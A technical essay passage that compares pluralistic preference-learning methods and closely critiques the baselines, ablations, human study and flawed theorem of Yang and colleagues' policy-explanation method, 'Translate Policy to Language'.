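In the coffee experiment, choosing at random served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did, because following the overall majority hurt several groups. The sky experiment is closer to the bank's problem, but its readers were simulated and two of the six answers were factually wrong, which partly explains why random choice did so badly. In both experiments the policy chose from a short fixed list, so neither shows that the method works when a language model writes its own text.

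Deployed assistants already have some of the information this approach needs. Brodkey and colleagues point to custom instructions, settings and persistent memory, all documented by OpenAI. These features let a model adapt to a user when it answers, without being trained on group rewards. A bank could even more simply ask applicants whether they want the plain or the technical version, which also avoids guessing from age or gender.

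### When one reward is good enough

Training with a single reward requires only one reward model, one policy and anonymous comparisons. MaxMin-RLHF requires several comparisons from each identifiable rater and a reward model for every group. Nash learning requires a model that compares pairs of responses throughout training, and a group-conditioned policy must be given each user's groups when it answers.

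The extra work brings little benefit when people mostly agree. Liu and colleagues prove that RLHF and Nash learning produce the same response if one Bradley–Terry model describes everyone's pooled choices and the KL penalty is negligible. On most pairs in Zhang and colleagues' two datasets, raters did not seriously disagree. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained a policy on a single reward with equal groups, it still beat the starting model for all six groups.

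Before paying for a more elaborate method, the bank can check whether its raters agree. It could have both novices and experts judge a few hundred pairs to see whether the groups have different favourites, and ask how much each group dislikes the other's favourite. If the experts only slightly prefer B, a single reward that favours A does little harm. If they need B for appeals, the bank should offer both A and B. If every group prefers C, all of these rules will favour it, and the money is better spent on rerunning the loan model with a different postcode.

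## A test with RLHF and RLAIF as baselines

*Translate Policy to Language* (Yang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) claims that its method explains decisions better than "state-of-the-art RLHF and RLAIF baselines". The method's reward depends on whether a reader can infer the decision from the explanation, not on whether the explanation sounds good. The paper gives most of the baselines' settings, which makes the claim unusually easy to examine. An earlier version, *Policy-to-Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), provides a second set of results.

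### A reward for each sentence

The explaining model receives only the context of a decision. For a multiple-choice question, the context is the question and its options. For a unit in StarCraft II, it is four consecutive time steps of the unit's situation and actions, with the last action missing.

A second language model, called the reader model here, then estimates which decision the explanation points to. Its prompt contains the context, the first k sentences of the explanation, and an ending such as "Therefore, the correct answer is", followed by each option in turn. The scores it gives to the options, rescaled to add up to 1, become the probabilities p_k. The reward for sentence k is

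r_k = p_k(true decision) − p_(k−1)(true decision)

Suppose the reader model gives "refused" a probability of 0.50 from the loan application alone, then 0.55, 0.90 and 0.85 after each of three sentences. The rewards for the sentences are 0.05, 0.35 and −0.05. They add up to 0.35, the last probability minus the first, because the intermediate probabilities cancel. Splitting the reward therefore gives PPO information about which sentence helped without changing the explanation's total reward, so explanation C could still get as much as A.

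### Learning from successful readings

The reader model makes mistakes. In one law question, a woman slips on an egg roll in a restaurant. The correct option says that she can recover damages because the egg roll had been on the floor for a long time, and a similar option says only that it was unsafe. The explanation stressed how long the egg roll had been there, but the reader model still gave the wrong option a probability of 0.93 and the right one 0.07.

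To correct such mistakes, Yang and colleagues train a *rectified flow*, a kind of generative model that also underlies the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. It turns random noise into estimates of the reader model's probabilities. For a question with four options, let z₀ be four random numbers and z₁ the four probabilities. Training takes points on the straight line between them,

z_t = t·z₁ + (1 − t)·z₀, for t between 0 and 1

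and teaches a network φ to predict the direction of the line by minimising ‖(z₁ − z₀) − φ(t, z_t)‖². To estimate the probabilities for a new explanation, the flow starts from fresh random numbers and follows φ from t = 0 to t = 1 in a few steps. An attention layer gives φ access to what the reader model has computed about the text.

The flow trains only on explanations from which the reader model ranked the true decision first. Yang and colleagues hope it will then also correctly judge some explanations that the reader model misreads. For the egg roll, the flow gave the right option 0.93. Its four outputs add up to 1.17, so they are not strictly probabilities.

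Training begins with three passes of SFT on explanations written by o1-mini. In each later round, the explaining model writes three explanations per training example, and the reader model selects the successful ones. The flow trains on these for 100 passes, and PPO then trains the explaining model for 10 passes on the flow's rewards. Yang and colleagues ran two rounds, because a third added little. The whole process took 14 to 30 hours on four A100 processors, while SFT took an hour at most.

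Different random starting numbers give different outputs for the same explanation, so the flow represents a spread of judgements. PPO receives the average of these outputs, so disagreement never enters the objective, although the abstract presents the spread as a way to capture the variety of human opinion. An explanation that gets 0.6 on every draw earns the same reward as one that gets 0.3 or 0.9 equally often. Training a policy on the mean of a distributional reward model discards disagreement in the same way. The flow also learns from one language model's outputs, so its spread doesn't show how people disagree.

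PPO receives one more reward at the last token: 1 if the decision comes out right and 0 if it does not.

### The results

The table gives the share of explanations from which the evaluator inferred the right answer on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems.

| Training | What the explaining model learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New method | The flow's rewards | 80.4% |
| KTO | o1-mini's explanations, labelled good or bad | 75.8% |
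| DPO | Pairs of o1-mini's explanations | 75.3% |
| Skywork | A downloaded reward model, adapted to the task | 72.9% |
| PPO | A reward model trained on o1-mini's pairs | 71.9% |
| No flow | The reader model's raw probabilities | 69.4% |
| SFT | o1-mini's preferred explanations | 66.7% |

The test has about 3,000 problems, so the lead over KTO is roughly 138 problems, too many to explain by the choice of questions. On questions from four professional subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the new method scored 77.2%, Skywork 73.7%, PPO 72.3% and SFT 68.9%. There are only about 809 of these questions, so the lead over Skywork is about 28 questions. On SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark, the new method scored 76.4%, DPO 71.3%, PPO 65.3% and SFT 58.2%.

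The fourth benchmark, AI2-THOR, simulates robots doing household tasks together. Yang and colleagues started with eight tasks, used GPT-4o to expand the set to 59, and tested on the 30% not used in training. With only about 18 test tasks, one extra success raises the success rate by more than five percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little.

The lead shrinks or disappears under some conditions. This table shows the new method's accuracy minus that of its best competitor, in percentage points.

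| Condition | SMAC | MMLU | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different starting model, Llama 3.1 8B | +2.6 | +2.0 | +3.7 |
| Explicit decisions masked | +4.1 | +2.9 | +3.3 |
| No SFT before training | +5.2 | −1.6 | −0.9 |

The masked test compared the new method only with KTO and with ReFT, which combines SFT on worked reasoning with reinforcement learning. Without SFT, KTO and Skywork beat the new method on MMLU, and KTO and ReFT beat it on MathQA. Yang and colleagues suggest that the flow needs SFT first because an untrained explaining model produces too few successes to learn from. If so, the method, like the baselines, needs a stronger model's explanations to start from.

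People also did better with the new explanations. Each of 45 participants read explanations for three random problems and chose the decision they thought each explanation pointed to. They were right 89.2% of the time with the new method and 59.1% of the time with DPO. With 135 answers for each method, that would be about 120 right answers versus 80, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance if the answers are independent.

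The 30-point gap is oddly large, though, because the new method led DPO by only 5.1 points in the automatic tests on both MathQA and SMAC. Perhaps people need clear reasoning more than GPT-4o does. The participants may also have shared a small pool of problems, so a few bad DPO explanations could account for much of the difference. A larger study would gain more from adding problems than from adding people.

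The participants also chose which explanation seemed most logical, which took the least effort and which made it easiest to pick an answer. According to the abstract, the new method did better on all three. These are judgements of plausibility, and Yang and colleagues note that an explanation can make it easy to choose an answer and still lead to the wrong prediction.

### Explaining or solving

On MMLU and MathQA, the "decision" that the model explains is the correct answer from the answer key, not a choice made by an agent. A model that solves the problem and writes out its working will lead a reader to that answer, so the measure cannot distinguish better explanations from better problem solving.

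In one MathQA example from the paper, an auction house charges a commission of 18% on the first $50,000 of a sale and 10% on the rest, and the model has to explain what sale price gives a commission of $24,000. The sample explanation sets up the equation and solves it to get $200,000, one of the options. This is a good worked solution, but it doesn't describe how anyone else reached a decision.

Masking the explicit decisions lowered the new method's MathQA accuracy from 80.4% to 76.8%, so most of its score does not come from stating the answer. Masked explanations can still reveal the answer, though, because a reader can finish a calculation that is missing only its last line.

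A better test would use the answers of an agent that makes mistakes. If the agent gets 70% of the problems right, a model that explains only correct solutions would lead readers to the agent's answer at most 70% of the time. To score higher, the model would have to explain some of the agent's errors, which requires knowing something about the agent. Researchers would also need to know how often readers infer the agent's answer from the problem alone.

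AI2-THOR has a similar difficulty. The model is prompted to help the robots break a task into steps, and the measure is how often the robots succeed. The sample output specifies which robot should move next and what it should pick up. A good plan would score well even if it explained nothing.

StarCraft is the fairest of the four, because the decisions come from a policy the researchers had already trained, and there is no answer key for what it should have done. Even here, the reward supports the prediction more than the reasons. In one example, the policy moved a unit north. After training, the explanation correctly gives the direction as north and suggests that the unit may be seeking a better vantage point, cover or a clearer line of sight. No enemies are in view, so the same reasons would suit a move in any direction.

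Yang and colleagues say that their method guarantees behavioural faithfulness but does not analyse the agent's internal mechanism. The claim of a guarantee is too strong, since the explanations lead to the wrong action in almost a quarter of the StarCraft cases. Predicting one decision correctly also does not test the reasons an explanation gives. To test them, researchers could place an enemy to the north, rerun the policy, and check whether a reader of the explanation predicts the change.

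### What the baselines were

The abstract describes the new method as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and all the baselines also learned from AI-written text. The explanations for PPO, DPO and KTO came from o1-mini, so "RLHF" refers here to the algorithms, not the source of the feedback.

People rated a small sample of these explanations from 1 (unreadable) to 4 (natural and human-like). Such ratings can identify bad writing, but they don't record which of two sound explanations a person prefers. Someone might give both a 4 and still strongly prefer one.

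Using o1-mini also affected what the baselines learned. Each pair contrasts an argument for the right answer with an argument for a wrong one, so a model trained on the pairs learns mainly to argue for the right answer. It learns little about how to choose between a clear and a confusing argument for that answer. Yang and colleagues wrote their own data because, they say, general preference datasets cover answers rather than explanations of answers, and human annotation would take too much work.

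The comparison includes three of the four arrangements called RLAIF. A language model wrote the pairs for PPO, DPO and KTO, a language model scored explanations directly in the run without the flow, and Skywork started from a downloaded reward model. It leaves out both the classic arrangement, in which an AI rater compares explanations the policy wrote, and a reward model trained on human comparisons of explanations. Those two would be the natural baselines for a claim about RLAIF and RLHF.

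Skywork is also hard to interpret as a baseline. According to the appendix, Yang and colleagues used the Skywork reward model as the base model, fine-tuned it to write explanations and then applied PPO. But a reward model outputs a score instead of text. If they converted it back to generate text, its results may depend more on the conversion than on the quality of Skywork's rewards.

### What could explain the gain

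The new reward's resemblance to the final test can't fully explain its results. Both measure whether a language model can infer the decision, but the reader model's raw probabilities resemble the test just as closely, and training on them gave 69.4% on MathQA, below PPO's 71.9%.

Rewarding sentences separately seems to help a little. When Yang and colleagues gave the new method one reward per explanation, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on SMAC, 1.5 on MMLU and 3.1 on MathQA. Rewarding the PPO baseline for each sentence raised its accuracy by 3.5 points on SMAC and 1.5 on MathQA but did not help on MMLU.

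The flow makes a much larger difference, 11 points on MathQA. But replacing its attention layer with a simpler network lowered the score to 72.8%, losing 7.6 of those 11 points. That version still produced a spread of outputs, so the spread by itself can't add much. The gain seems to depend on how well the flow processes the explanation.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues collected explanations from which the reader model had failed to infer the true decision. They used o1-mini to sort these into bad explanations and good ones that the reader model had misread. The flow ranked the true decision first for about 80% of the misread explanations but only about 5% of the bad ones. If it had just memorised the answers, it would have done well on both groups. The result depends on how accurately o1-mini sorted the explanations, but it is the paper's best evidence that the flow corrects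 the reader model's mistakes.

The true decisions may also contribute more directly, through the final reward of 0 or 1. When Yang and colleagues flipped that reward at random 3% of the time, accuracy on MMLU fell from 77.2% to 74.3%. They call this decrease slight, but 2.9 points is most of the 3.5-point lead over Skywork. Unless the drop is ordinary variation between runs, the final reward strongly influences training. According to the appendix, the PPO baseline gets its reward only from a model trained on o1-mini's pairs. Adding the same 0-or-1 reward to PPO would show how much of the gap comes from access to the answer during training.

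The training settings also differed. The new method and the baseline both use PPO, but the new method ran for 20 passes in total, compared with 10 for the baseline, and started with a higher learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

| Method | Starting learning rate | New method's rate divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.00002 | 1 |
| DPO | 0.000005 | 4 |
| PPO | 0.000003 | 6.7 |
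| KTO | 0.0000005 | 40 |

Different algorithms can need different learning rates, so the ratios for DPO and KTO do not show that their rates were too low. The ratio for PPO is more worrying because the algorithm is the same. Yang and colleagues took the baseline rates from the recommendations of TRL, a software library, but these are starting points for tuning. All the methods used batches of 12, although Xu and colleagues had found that PPO improved with batches well above 64. The small batches could have held back the new method as well.

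The run without the flow partly controls for these settings. The description of the ablation implies that this run kept the new method's learning rate and number of passes. If so, more aggressive training doesn't produce the gain by itself, though it might still help when the rewards are accurate and hurt when they are noisy.

The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests a more general reason. It argues that reinforcement learning keeps outperforming simpler methods such as DPO, though by a margin that is hard to quantify. In this experiment, however, PPO finished behind both DPO and KTO.

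The most plausible account is that the flow works because its training examples are chosen using the answer key and its attention layer gives it access to the text. If so, an ordinary network with the same attention layer and examples could do about as well while outputting one estimate per explanation. Comparing the two would show whether learning a distribution adds anything.

### The theorem

Yang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the flow. They assume that the reader model's judgements, p̂, equal human judgements, p, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_r. Theorem 1 then limits how far the flow's output can be from the human judgements:

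W₂(flow, p) ≤ L √|A| |σ − σ_r| + ε

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. |A| is the number of possible decisions, σ is the standard deviation of the flow's starting noise, L limits how much the flow can stretch distances, and ε is the error in fitting p̂.

If σ equals σ_r and the fit is perfect, the right-hand side is zero, which implies that a flow trained only on noisy judgements would recover the human ones exactly. This result is suspect, because a perfect copy of noisy judgements still contains the noise.

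The mistake lies in the last step of the proof, which treats the distance between p̂ and p as zero. Lemma 2, in the same appendix, gives that distance as √|A| σ_r. (It is exactly that when everyone agrees, and at most that otherwise.)

A small example shows that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose that people all make the same judgement about a loan, so p is a single point, which we place at zero. With two possible decisions and σ_r = 0.1, the reader model's judgements scatter around zero with standard deviation 0.1 in each direction. If the flow starts from noise with the same standard deviation and leaves it unchanged, its output matches the reader model perfectly, so ε = 0, L = 1 and the bound is 0. But the true distance from the human judgement is √2 × 0.1, or about 0.14.

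Putting the missing distance back gives

W₂(flow, p) ≤ L √|A| |σ − σ_r| + ε + √|A| σ_r

For a model without a flow, Lemma 2 gives a bound of ε′ + √|A| σ_r, where ε′ is that model's fitting error. The corrected theorem has the same noise term, so it gives no reason to expect that a flow removes noise. The appendix also has a more general bound that does contain the noise term. Yang and colleagues say that this bound reduces to Theorem 1 when the noise is normal, but in the example it gives about 0.34, not 0.

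The validity of the new method's accuracy results, the ablations and the human study depends on how the researchers ran the experiments, not on the theorem. The theorem also leaves out the step that probably removes the most errors in practice, which is training the flow only on explanations that led to the true decision.

Yang and colleagues cite the method's stability across values of σ as support for the theory. As σ² increased from 0.5 to 1 to 5, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.2% to 78.1% on MMLU and fell from 80.9% to 80.4% to 78.3% on MathQA. These results are useful evidence that σ needs little tuning, but they provide little evidence about the theorem because nobody knows σ_r. The main results use σ² = 1, which was not the best of the three values on either benchmark, so the researchers did not pick the most flattering setting.

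### What a fair baseline must hold equal

Yang and colleagues trained most of the methods on the same o1-mini explanations, but the new method also used the true decision to reward every new explanation. For the data to be equal, the baselines should have the same access to the true decision. One way to arrange this is to have the explaining model write several explanations for each problem, rank them with the flow's rewards and train DPO on the resulting pairs. If DPO then matched the new method, the gain would come from the reward. If it still did worse, PPO or the repeated rounds would account for more of the gain.

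Tuning is harder to equalise, because the same settings can suit one algorithm better than another. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* puts 51 algorithms in one code base and fixes the model family, data, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, so that only the loss and the components it needs should vary. This removes many accidental differences, but a learning rate that suits PPO may be far too high for KTO. For a study of explanations, it would be fairer to give each method the same number of trial runs, choose its best settings on separate validation problems, and report results from several random seeds.

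*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing its method only with models that other groups trained and published, so nobody can accuse its researchers of training a weak baseline. However, this gave the researchers less control over the comparison. No published model matched theirs in both amount of data and number of parameters, so they made two comparisons and limited their claim to what the weaker one supports. Few suitable published models exist for explanations, so training the baselines is probably unavoidable.

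The test should also give each method the same budget, either in KL divergence or in computation. The appendix on baselines lists learning rates, passes and batch sizes but gives no value of β, so a reader can't tell how far each policy could drift. A computing budget should include the 14 to 30 hours spent training the flow, because a baseline could use that time to search more settings or to run best-of-n with its own reward model.

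The evaluator must be independent of the reward. In the earlier version of the paper, the reader model that supplied the rewards was also the evaluator, which gave the new method an advantage. The conference version uses GPT-4o instead. On MathQA, the new method's lead over PPO fell from 11.5 points to 8.5 and its lead over DPO from 7.3 to 5.1, while its lead over KTO stayed at 4.6. Other changes between the versions may have contributed to the smaller leads, but the new method still came first. GPT-4o might favour text that resembles o1-mini's, since both come from the same company, but this is unlikely to explain the new method's lead because all the trained methods learned from o1-mini's explanations.

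Even an independent evaluator can ask readers to infer the wrong thing. In the bank example, readers should predict what happens when the postcode changes as well as infer the original refusal.
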